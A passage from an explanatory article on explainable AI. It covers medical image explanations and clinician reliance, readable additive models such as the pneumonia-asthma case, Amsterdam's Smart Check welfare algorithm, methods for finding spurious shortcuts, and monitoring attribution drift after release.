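The gap in accuracy was statistically clear when the advice was correct, but not when it was wrong, where the gap was small and based on only 429 of the 1,735 readings. Correct advice with a box helped most for a rib fracture, which 64% of physicians who saw the box diagnosed, compared with 46% of those who saw an example. That makes sense, because another patient's fracture doesn't show where to look on this patient's ribs.

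When the assistant's advice was correct, boxes helped radiologists only if its stated confidence was low, and helped the other physicians only if it was high.

The team also calculated "simple trust", a measure of how quickly physicians aligned their diagnosis with the advice or moved away from it. It was higher with boxes, by almost the same amount whether the advice was right (1.37 on the team's scale) or wrong (1.32). Paul Yi, a senior author, warned in the RSNA release that physicians may rely too much on the computer.

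Simple trust measures something closer to reliance than trust. The type of explanation made no clear difference to how useful the physicians rated the advice or how confident they felt in their diagnosis, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the effect.

Quick agreement with wrong advice is a danger, but physicians who saw the boxes still made more correct diagnoses overall, 76% against 71%. If the averages in the table held for other assistants, boxes would lead to more correct diagnoses whenever the advice was right more than a quarter of the time. This comparison counts every error equally, though, and missing a collapsed lung is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary scan.

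Since every physician got one explanation or the other, the experiment can't show whether either was better than none. A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study that made this comparison, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a prediction and a gradient heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

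The advantage of feature explanations over examples may not carry over to other tasks either. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, 121 participants diagnosed throat infections with AI advice, which came with general performance figures, the contribution of each feature, or an example. Participants in all three groups caught an average of between 60% and 62% of infections.

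### Whether heatmaps protect clinicians from a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested the safeguard by giving clinicians a model with a built-in bias. The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone.

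Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely the cause was to be pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Two cases came without AI, to measure how accurate the clinicians were on their own. Some of the others came with predictions from a standard model, and some with predictions from a systematically biased one.

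Clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their baseline when they used the standard model with its explanations. It fell 11.3 points with the biased model, and the explanations did not make up for the loss.

The explanations had nevertheless exposed the fault. They clearly marked irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. To benefit, a clinician had to notice that the heatmap highlighted the bones, realise that bone density is no evidence for the diagnosis, and discount the prediction. A developer who examined hundreds of these heatmaps would be more likely to spot the pattern than a clinician with one patient.

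Chapagai and colleagues found a different failure in their test, where the maps for false findings mostly looked normal. Here the maps looked wrong, and the clinicians still followed the model.

### From simulated readings to hospitals

In experiments like these, researchers know the right diagnosis and decide who sees which explanation, so they can attribute a difference in accuracy to the explanation. They can also deliberately give wrong advice, which would be unacceptable with real patients.

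Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that their website lacked the time pressure of a real department, and that no patient's health depended on the answers. Eight cases are also too few to learn when an assistant tends to be wrong. A radiologist who had used it for a year might know to ignore the boxes it draws on ribs, or might have stopped checking its boxes. The researchers also chose to make a quarter of the advice wrong, whereas a real system's error rate depends on the hospital.

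Some evidence comes from real use. The systematic review rated only eight studies, about 16% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias, and these included prospective deployments as well as experiments and surveys. In one of the surveys, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM explanations highly for trust and ease of understanding. These ratings don't show whether the heatmaps improved diagnoses.

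To measure the heatmap's effect, a hospital would have to run the same model with and without the heatmap and compare the results with confirmed diagnoses. If it instead compared a department that has the whole system with one that has no AI, it would attribute the prediction's effect to the heatmap. For the neurosurgeons, the prediction alone accounted for 5.2 of the 6 points gained.

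## Readable models for pneumonia risk and for welfare checks in Amsterdam

A readable model doesn't need a separate explanation, which might misrepresent it. The toy credit score is readable, but its straight lines are too crude for many tasks. For example, the risk of dying from pneumonia is about the same at 25 as at 45, then rises steeply from the late sixties.

A generalized additive model (GAM) allows for this by giving each feature a curve instead of a straight line. If p is the probability of some outcome, such as death, the model is:

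log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each x is a feature, such as age, and each f is the curve for that feature. The starting value β₀ sets the average risk. The left side is the log odds, a scale on which 0 means a 50% chance and each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

### One set of curves, two kinds of account

The curves, printed as graphs, are a global explanation. For a local explanation, the reader looks up one patient's value on each curve and adds the results. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained a model of this type on pneumonia patients' records. The table uses approximate readings from their curves for an invented patient who is otherwise average.

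| Part of the model | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Starting value (about a 10% risk of death) | −2.2 |
| Age 86 | +0.35 |
| Temperature above 41.5°C | +1.0 |
| Everything else | 0 |
| Total | −0.85 |

A total of −0.85 corresponds to a 30% risk. For a patient under 50 with the same fever, the age curve gives −0.27 and the risk is 19%.

This account is exact because the model computes the risk by adding these numbers. Caruana and colleagues shifted each curve to average zero over the training patients. In a model with only single-feature curves, each contribution is therefore also the feature's SHAP value on the log-odds scale, with those patients as the baseline. Unlike a SHAP value, the whole curve shows whether a higher value of the feature would raise or lower the risk.

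*InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) explains how the explainable boosting machine, a modern GAM from Microsoft, learns its curves. The program starts with flat curves. Using one feature at a time, it fits small decision trees to the remaining errors and adds a small fraction of the result to that feature's curve. It cycles through all the features this way, thousands of times at the recommended settings, in steps so small that the order of the features doesn't matter. The result is a lookup table for each feature, so a prediction takes only lookups and additions.

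### What a sum of curves leaves out

A sum of separate curves cannot represent an interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on another. For example, the toy lender added a 12-point penalty for applicants who have both a missed payment and less than three years at their address. The table shows how well two separate effects can approximate this penalty if the four possible groups have equal numbers of applicants.

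| Applicant | Real penalty | Best additive imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Three years or more, no missed payment | 0 | +3 |
| Three years or more, missed payment | 0 | −3 |
| Under three years, no missed payment | 0 | −3 |
| Under three years, missed payment | −12 | −9 |

If every group's score were off by 3 points, the explanation would still be faithful to the additive model, but the model would be less accurate.

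Explainable boosting machines can restore much of this accuracy by adding terms for pairs of features, each shown as a coloured grid. The pneumonia model used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, including age and cancer. Among patients with cancer, the youngest had the highest risk, while among other patients, risk rose with age.

Pairs make the model harder to read. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, give this example:

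f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂

The two single-feature curves slope downwards. But if both features rise from 1 to 2, the output doubles from 0.8 to 1.6, because the pair term outweighs both curves. A reader who looked only at the single curves would wrongly expect the output to fall. The program can also pick the wrong pairs. Shree Charran R (2023) warns of spurious interactions and of one feature dominating all the pairs in *Cross Feature Selection to Eliminate Spurious Interactions and Single Feature Dominance*.

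### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

In the mid-1990s, a research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived.)

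One of the readable rules that a program learned from the same kind of data was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent patients with asthma home without the treatment that had made their risk look low.

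The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to fix it, such as removing the asthma column and retraining, but they decided against the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. If pregnant women had also received unusually aggressive care, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowers risk but let them change the weight by hand.

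Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. Their model with pairs of features had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for boosted trees. The neural networks had achieved a similar AUC on the same data. The asthma effect appeared again, and a developer could remove it by setting the curve to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. *GAM Changer* (2021) presents a tool that lets doctors make such edits themselves.

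The records can't show how high the new curve should be, because few of these patients went without intensive care. Doctors have to supply that number. Even setting the curve to zero is a guess, and zero is probably too low. Deleting the asthma column and retraining might not work either, because the curves for related features, such as wheezing, could take over part of the effect.

The curves also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, possibly for the same reason. The 1990s team also had readable models but did not notice this. A reader can spot a fault in a curve only if they know enough medicine to find it odd and take the time to look.

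The approach is also harder to use with large models. A second model, which predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, had more than 4,000 terms, so Caruana and colleagues showed only the six that raised each patient's risk most. One patient, with a 93% predicted risk, had been an inpatient 19 times in the past year. The exact explanation of a single prediction was still useful, but the full model was too long to check for another pattern like the asthma one.

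### Different curves from the same data

Details in the pneumonia curves may not reflect the disease itself. For example, the risk jumps at age 67. Caruana and colleagues suggest this may be related to retirement, but they warn that such details could also come from chance or from features missing from the data.

When features overlap, different curves can predict almost equally well. Zhang and colleagues showed this with artificial data in which they knew the true causes. A model that used the right three features had an average error of 0.528. A model that replaced one of them with a related feature had an error of 0.539, but it would have led a reader to conclude that the wrong feature mattered. *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (2018) also gives an example with three possible outcomes instead of two, in which six sets of curves, some rising, some falling and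 some oscillating, make identical predictions.

This freedom can be useful. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) describes a method that searches many models that perform almost equally well for one that suits an expert, such as a diabetes model in which risk only falls as blood pressure rises. But a developer could use the same search to find a model whose curves look unobjectionable.

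### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing an algorithm called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants at home, and more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors.

The Netherlands had good reason to be careful, because nearly 35,000 parents had been wrongly accused of childcare benefit fraud in a scandal involving a national risk-profiling algorithm. The government resigned over it in 2021. Amsterdam gave its code and test results to Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) presents their investigation, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare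 fraud algorithm* describes the tests in detail.

The city chose an explainable boosting machine with 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses. It left out nationality, gender and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. In *Researchworthiness*, its public description of the system in the Algorithm Register, the city emphasised that the algorithm shows which data led to a label. Staff would check each flagged application before a full investigation, and a different employee would make the final decision.

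The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations. Staff had labelled more than half of these cases as worth investigating, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city admitted that the labels were partly subjective.

### The bias tests

The first model, tested in 2022, was by some measures biased against people without Dutch nationality. The table gives the figures Lighthouse Reports obtained.

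| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The first three measures show a bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last shows one against Dutch applicants. They conflict because the share of applicants who counted as worth investigating differed between the groups. The figures imply that it was about 60% for the non-Dutch applicants in the data, compared with 47% for the Dutch. When such rates differ, no realistic model can make the groups equal on every measure.

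The city chose to equalise the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It changed how much each past case counted, then retrained the model. Among cases worth investigating, it gave less weight to applicants with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones, and it did the reverse among the other cases. This nearly closed the gap between the two groups, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew.

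The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### The live pilot and the clients' objections

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the retrained model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications worth investigating. The bias had also reversed, so that the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

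Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold that was too low, which the city could have raised. It found no such simple reason for the reversed bias. In a pilot of this size, some of that bias may have been due to chance.

The project's manager wanted to keep testing for about another year. But Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023, and later said that he would have struggled to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The city estimated the cost at about 535,000 euros. Applications went back to the caseworkers, who also had biases.

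Before any of these tests, the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, had asked the city to stop. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It considered the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city had accepted some of the council's advice, such as leaving out age. Open Research Amsterdam, a city platform, credits the council with "valuable input" but doesn't mention that it wanted the project to end.

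A clearer explanation of the scores would probably not have changed the council's mind, because the council objected to scoring applicants at all. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes research consistent with this, in which even the offer of a right to appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly.

### What readability contributed in Amsterdam

The fault in the pneumonia model was visible in a single curve, but the bias in Smart Check came from how the curves combined with the mix of people who applied. Suppose having more addresses raises the score, and recent migrants have moved more often than other people. The curve for addresses adds the same amount to the score of everyone with four addresses, but the model would still flag recent migrants more often. Seeing this requires data on who applies, which isn't in the model.

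The tests that exposed the bias compared the model's flags with the investigators' findings for each group, so they would have worked just as well on a model that nobody could read. The journalists also invented an applicant to see how the model would score that person, which requires only black-box access.

The Amsterdam welfare model was readable, so people could check how each of its 15 features affected the score. They could not learn from the model whether the old labels were right, which measure of fairness to use, or whether the city should profile applicants. *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, which examines a black-box fraud model in a major Dutch city, argues that an explanation should cover the whole system, including the institutions around the model.

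### Rudin's case for readable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known argument for using readable models in such decisions. Rudin treats a post-hoc explanation as a second model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches the original 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the reader doesn't know which ones.

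An explanation that closely imitates a model's outputs may still give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so an explanation that uses race could reproduce the scores of a model that does not use race.

COMPAS also needs more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks get 1% of the entries wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. On data from Broward County in Florida, a much shorter model was about as accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

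- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences

A program called CORELS found these rules by minimising:

(share of cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, for example, the program adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard, which Rudin gives as one reason people avoid readable models. Another is that companies can't easily charge for three rules that anyone can copy.

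Rudin proposed that the law should forbid black-box models for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

The argument is strongest against explanations that imitate a whole model. Some post-hoc explanations are narrower and can be exactly true. If a lender says that 1,000 euros more income would have led to approval, running the model once with the higher income can confirm it. Rudin replies that such an explanation doesn't help a judge or loan officer who has information the model didn't use, because they can't tell how much that information should change the score.

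### Accuracy, images and text

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for tables of meaningful features. Nori and colleagues compared the explainable boosting machine with four other models on five such datasets. It had the highest AUC, or tied for the highest, on four and was 0.006 behind XGBoost on the fifth. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) also describes the model's accuracy as comparable to XGBoost's.

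XGBoost clearly beat logistic regression in the FinRegLab and Stanford test, but it also used many more features. The team didn't try an explainable boosting machine, which might have matched XGBoost but would have left a lender with 652 curves to read.

The objection is stronger for images and text, because a curve for one pixel would mean nothing. Nobody has built a readable replacement for a large language model. Rudin answers that developers can build some readable structure into a neural network. MedicalPatchNet, the X-ray network that scores each square of the image separately, does this with almost no loss of accuracy.

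A concept bottleneck model uses medical concepts rather than locations in an image. It first estimates findings a radiologist would name, such as fluid around the lung, and then calculates the diagnosis from those estimates alone. A physician who disagrees with an estimate can correct it and see how the diagnosis changes. However, how the model makes the estimates is still opaque, and an estimate labelled "fluid" may also carry other information from the image.

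Neural additive models, which Zhang and colleagues review, use a small neural network to learn each curve of a GAM. They still need meaningful features as inputs, and their flexible curves make the problem of overlapping features worse.

### Whether readers catch more errors

Rudin expects people to find mistakes more easily in a model they can read. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two or eight features. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some participants also saw the model's coefficients.

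People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, even though following the model more would have made them more accurate.

The team also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and ignored the ratio of bedrooms to bathrooms, so its price was far too high. People who saw the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who didn't. In the first experiment, people with the readable two-feature model reported slightly more confidence in its predictions than people with the eight-feature black box, but this difference did not appear in the second experiment.

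The model made its mistake because it lacked an interaction, and a list of coefficients doesn't show what is missing. The participants were also members of the public looking at one apartment at a time, whereas Caruana and colleagues were experts examining a whole model before anyone used it. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against showing a model's workings to every user than against building readable models.

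Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients had distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, participants estimated each price before they saw the model, and those who saw the coefficients corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients almost disappeared.

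## Finding faults before release and monitoring a model in use

Unlike the people in the apartment experiments, a developer can examine thousands of predictions before anyone relies on a model. At that stage, the developer wants to know whether the model has learned something it shouldn't use, as the pneumonia model did with asthma, and once the model is in use, whether its behaviour has changed.

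### Planting a fault on purpose

Nobody normally has a full list of a model's faults, so it is hard to tell how many an explanation method misses. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by building known faults into their models.

They trained networks to judge bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise ten breeds of dog. In each case, they added an irrelevant signal to the training images of one class. For example, they pasted a hospital's tag onto every hand X-ray in the pre-puberty class. The other signals were a pattern of stripes and a blurred background.

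To check that a network had learned the signal, they added it to images the network had put in other classes and counted how many switched to the marked class. They called a network faulty if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% did for each of the signals.

They then tried three kinds of explanation. The first was heatmaps from four gradient methods.

The second was TCAV, a concept-based method. The developer collects images that show some concept, such as a wrist, and trains a small linear classifier to tell them apart from other images by the network's internal activity, h. The classifier's weights give a direction, v, that stands for the concept. For class k, with score fₖ, the method calculates:

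sensitivity = ∇ₕ fₖ(h) · v

A positive result means a small move towards the concept would raise the class's score. TCAV measures how often this happens across the images of the class. It can only test concepts the developer has thought of.

The third kind ranks the training images by their influence on one test image. Influence functions estimate, without retraining the network, how its error on the test image would change if a training image were given more weight. The calculation takes a lot of computation and can be inaccurate for large networks, so the team ran it on a simpler model that imitated each network.

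### Whether the explanations revealed the fault

The team used a similarity index to compare heatmaps. On this index, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The table gives the range across the four methods for the hand X-rays.

| Heatmaps compared | Hospital tag | Blurred background |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on a marked image, against an ideal map of the signal alone | 0.65 to 0.81 | 0.13 to 0.21 |
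| Faulty against normal network, on a clean image | 0.35 to 0.75 | 0.24 to 0.64 |
| Faulty against normal network, on a marked image | 0.51 to 0.68 | 0.47 to 0.51 |

The top row represents a developer who already suspects the signal and looks at images that contain it. The heatmaps found the tag fairly well but not the blur. (An appendix table gives much higher figures for what seems to be the same test on the blur, so that result is less certain.)

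The second row covers a developer who doesn't know about the signal and has only clean images. A high score means the faulty network's heatmaps look normal. Guided backpropagation scored 0.75 for the tag, but the other three methods scored below 0.4, so their heatmaps changed. That would help only a developer who had a normal network for comparison. Even then, retraining alone can change heatmaps considerably, as it did for the electrocardiogram networks.

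The bottom row shows the risk of a false alarm. Normal networks did not use the tag, but their heatmaps often highlighted it, so a developer who suspected the tag might reject a sound model.

TCAV raised fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when the team tested for them by name, but not the blur. When the team tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist, the faulty and normal networks gave similar results. The training-image rankings exposed a signal only if the developer started from a test image that contained it.

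A developer who knows which signal to look for can test for it directly, as the team did to sort its networks. Explanations would be most useful for finding signals nobody has thought of, but they did worst at that task.

### Whether people rejected the faulty model

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a model before. The team warned some participants about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median answers.

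| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and the concept scores rejected the faulty model. The paper concludes that no method worked without a warning, which is a little too strong, because unwarned people who saw any of the explanations rated the faulty model 3 instead of 4, a statistically significant drop. But those who saw training images also gave the normal model a 3, so these images seem to have made people more doubtful without helping them tell the models apart.

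### Later searches for unknown shortcuts

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that some explanation methods may detect unknown signals after all, and proposed a way to compare different kinds of methods.

A signal the developer doesn't know about can still be present in the images under inspection. Adebayo and colleagues' clean-image test removed it from those images too, which makes the signal much harder to find. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) gives the example of a network trained on pictures of sheep and cows that had learned to rely on an artificial red patch. It mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow. Grad-CAM could not highlight the patch because it wasn't in the picture. Tracing the error back to particular regions of the training images revealed the patch.

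If the signal is present, a developer can pool many local explanations and look for a pattern. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, did this for networks that recognise sounds. They trained one network on clips of applause that also contained laughter, for instance, and another on cars with male speech. Their program:

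1. silences short segments of a clip to see which ones affect the network's output
2. keeps the most important tenth of the segments
3. asks six audio-language models to describe what remains
4. has a language model pick out the descriptions that recur across 30 clips of the same class
5. keeps a concept if at least three of the six audio models led to it

Four of the five networks had learned a shortcut. The network for liquids, trained on clips with female speech, had a recall of 0.85 on clips with speech and 0.58 on clips without it. The program clearly identified three of the four shortcuts, such as "laughter" for the applause network. For the bird network, trained on clips with wind, it reported only a "continuous sound", which a developer would have to listen to in order to identify.

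The program raised no false alarm about the fifth network, which had not learned to associate dogs with clocks. This was the study's only real test for false alarms, because the clips for the comparison networks didn't contain the extra sounds.

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, start from an image network's mistakes. Their method needs white-box access and correctly labelled images, but nobody has to say what the shortcut might be. It breaks the network's internal activity into a small set of recurring concepts. For each misclassified image, it nudges the activity in the direction that would correct the mistake and records which concepts appear or disappear. The score for a concept is:

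score = ½ × (share of missed cases where it appears + share of false detections where it disappears)

Suppose a network has learned to recognise waterbirds by the water behind them. It misses waterbirds on land and mistakes land birds on water for waterbirds. If the correction adds the water concept in 70% of the missed cases and removes it in 60% of the false detections, the concept scores 0.65.

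On a standard set of bird pictures, concepts that scored above 0.55 reliably consisted mostly of background. Suppressing the highest-scoring concepts raised accuracy for the worst-served group by up to 17.9 percentage points, without retraining. The results were less clear on photographs of faces, where a network had linked blond hair with gender. None of the concepts matched gender closely, although suppressing the top ones still helped, by up to 10.4 points. The method also relies on the network's mistakes, which may be few if the test images contain the same shortcut as the training images.

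Another approach, SpRAy, sorts many heatmaps into clusters so that odd groups stand out, such as horse pictures whose heatmaps highlight a copyright tag. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that it performs poorly with complex features and when very few images lack the shortcut. These weaknesses also matter for repairs, because many of the methods they compared require knowing which images contain the shortcut.

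### Global tools for tables

With tabular data, the developer can start from a list of columns, and three common tools give a global account with only black-box access.

Permutation importance shuffles one column, so that each person gets someone else's value, and measures how much worse the model does. If a fracture model's accuracy falls from 90% to 75% when the developer shuffles the type of scanner, that column has an importance of 15 points and the model is probably relying on a shortcut. But if another column names the hospital, and each hospital has its own scanner, shuffling either column alone may make little difference. The method also needs the correct answers, which a developer has during testing but often lacks once the model is in use.

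To draw a partial dependence plot, the program gives everyone the same value v of one feature, leaves their other features alone, and averages the outputs:

PD(v) = average over all people i of f(v, other features of i)

This can mislead when features are correlated. Suppose a lender has three applicants, aged 25, 35 and 45, who have worked for 5, 15 and 25 years. Its model gives 12 points for 5 years of work and 3 more for each additional 10 years, but it returns 0 for anyone who would have started work before age 15, because its training data contained nobody like that.

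| Years in work | Score at age 25 | Score at age 35 | Score at age 45 | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 6 |

More experience raises the score of every applicant who could exist, but the plot falls from 12 to 6, so the developer would think the model penalises experience. The zeros come from invented people, such as a 25-year-old with 25 years of work. Permutation importance has the same problem, because shuffling also creates such people.

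Accumulated local effects avoid most of these impossible combinations. The program divides the range into intervals, here 0 to 10, 10 to 20 and 20 to 30 years. For each interval, it uses only the applicants whose years of work fall within it and compares their scores at the interval's two ends. In the first interval, the 25-year-old scores 3 points higher with 10 years of work than with 0. The 35-year-old and the 45-year-old also gain 3 points each across their intervals. Adding these differences gives a line that rises by 9 points over 30 years, which is what the model does for real applicants.

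The developer may still want to know about the zeros, in case someone mistypes an age. Accumulated local effects would hide them.

### Watching attributions after release

Once a model is in use, the correct answers may arrive late or never. A lender whose model predicts default within two years may have to wait that long to measure its accuracy. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) focuses on this period, when the developer has only the model's inputs and outputs.

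Developers can monitor attribution drift, a change in feature attributions over time. They compute SHAP values for a reference period when the model worked well, and then for each new batch of cases, using the same baseline. A statistical test compares the two sets of values for each feature, and the system raises an alert if they differ by more than a set amount.

Suppose the toy lender's applicants earned an average of 3,000 euros a month in the reference period. A comparison website then changes its form and starts sending household income instead of the applicant's own. The average rises to 4,200 euros, and the average contribution of income rises from 0 to +12 points. The refused applicant, who had 20 points, would now get the loan if they lived with someone who earned 1,000 euros. None of the new loans has had time to default, so the lender can't measure the damage yet, but the alert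 points to income and an engineer can check the form.

Monitoring the incomes themselves would have caught this too. Attributions have the advantage of reflecting how the model uses each input, so they would not have changed if the website had altered a column that the model ignores.

### When the alert is false

Suppose instead that the lender opens a branch in a city. The new applicants earn 1,000 euros more on average but have spent two years less at their addresses. Income now contributes 10 points more and years at the address 10 points less, so both features trigger an alert. If the formula predicts repayment as well for these people as for earlier applicants, nothing is wrong. The lender can't tell this from the alert, because it also showed a jump in income when the form changed.

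Chance also produces false alerts. If a lender tests 15 independent features every day and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, it will get at least one false alarm on 54% of days. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring with general drift detectors, which don't use attributions. One popular detector, the population stability index, often raised false alarms on batches of fewer than about 200 cases. Stricter thresholds to allow for multiple tests greatly reduced false alarms, but often made the detectors miss real changes. Engineers who get too many alerts may start to ignore them.

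### Tests of attribution monitoring

*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) compares all the features at once by training a second, simple model to tell new SHAP values apart from those of the reference period. If the second model does no better than guessing, the first model is treating the new cases like the old ones. If the second model succeeds, its coefficients show which features have changed.

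In one test, two features became slightly correlated, although the distribution of each stayed the same. Checks of each feature on its own found no change, but their SHAP values had clearly changed. The test used 50,000 samples, enough to detect even a very small shift.

In a test on census data, the team trained a model on Californians in 2014 to predict whether someone's commute took more than 20 minutes, then applied it to 2018 data from across the US. The SHAP values changed least for California and most for Puerto Rico, mainly because of citizenship status. The method didn't use the actual commuting times, so it showed where the model behaved differently but not where it was wrong. The team left open whether the method would work for images or text.

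The method can't detect concept shift, which is a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome. In a recession, people with the same incomes and addresses as before may default more often. Their scores and the explanations for those scores would stay the same, so the method would not raise an alert.

Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, tested attribution monitoring on data from the first months of COVID-19. They trained a model on pre-pandemic visits to the emergency department in Southampton, England, to predict which patients the hospital would admit. Its AUC fell from 0.856 before the pandemic to 0.826 during it. In March 2020, this drop was not yet statistically detectable, but the model was already giving more weight to breathing rate and to how patients had arrived.

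An alert at that point would have been useful. But the weight on breathing rate had also peaked from December 2019, probably because of flu, while the model's accuracy was stable. An alert then would have been a false warning about accuracy, though the hospital might have wanted to know about the flu. The researchers also worked with old records. A hospital finds out quickly whether it has admitted a patient, so the method would save it less time than it would save the lender, who has to wait years to learn an outcome.

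Later studies differ on how much SHAP values help. *DriftGuard* (2026) reports that changes in SHAP values help identify the causes of drift in supply-chain forecasts. *FMMO* (2026) found that TreeSHAP attributions often stayed stable even when a model's performance changed. A decision tree that imitated the whole model was more sensitive, but the experiments focused on catching real drift and didn't establish how often the tree would raise a false alarm.

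Explanations can also go out of date. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) examined anomaly-detection models that stayed the same while their inputs drifted. One measure of their performance fell by 24% to 30% over four periods. Explanations from earlier periods were still informative, but less faithful to the models' current decisions than new ones. A developer who investigates an alert should therefore compute new explanations instead of relying on those from before release.

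### What safety engineers ask for at each phase

In *Artificial intelligence explainability*, McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) approach these choices as safety engineers. They set out who needs an explanation at each phase and why.

| Phase | Who asks | What they have to decide | Explanation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | The company, regulators | Whether the system is fit to use | Global, covering the model and its training data |
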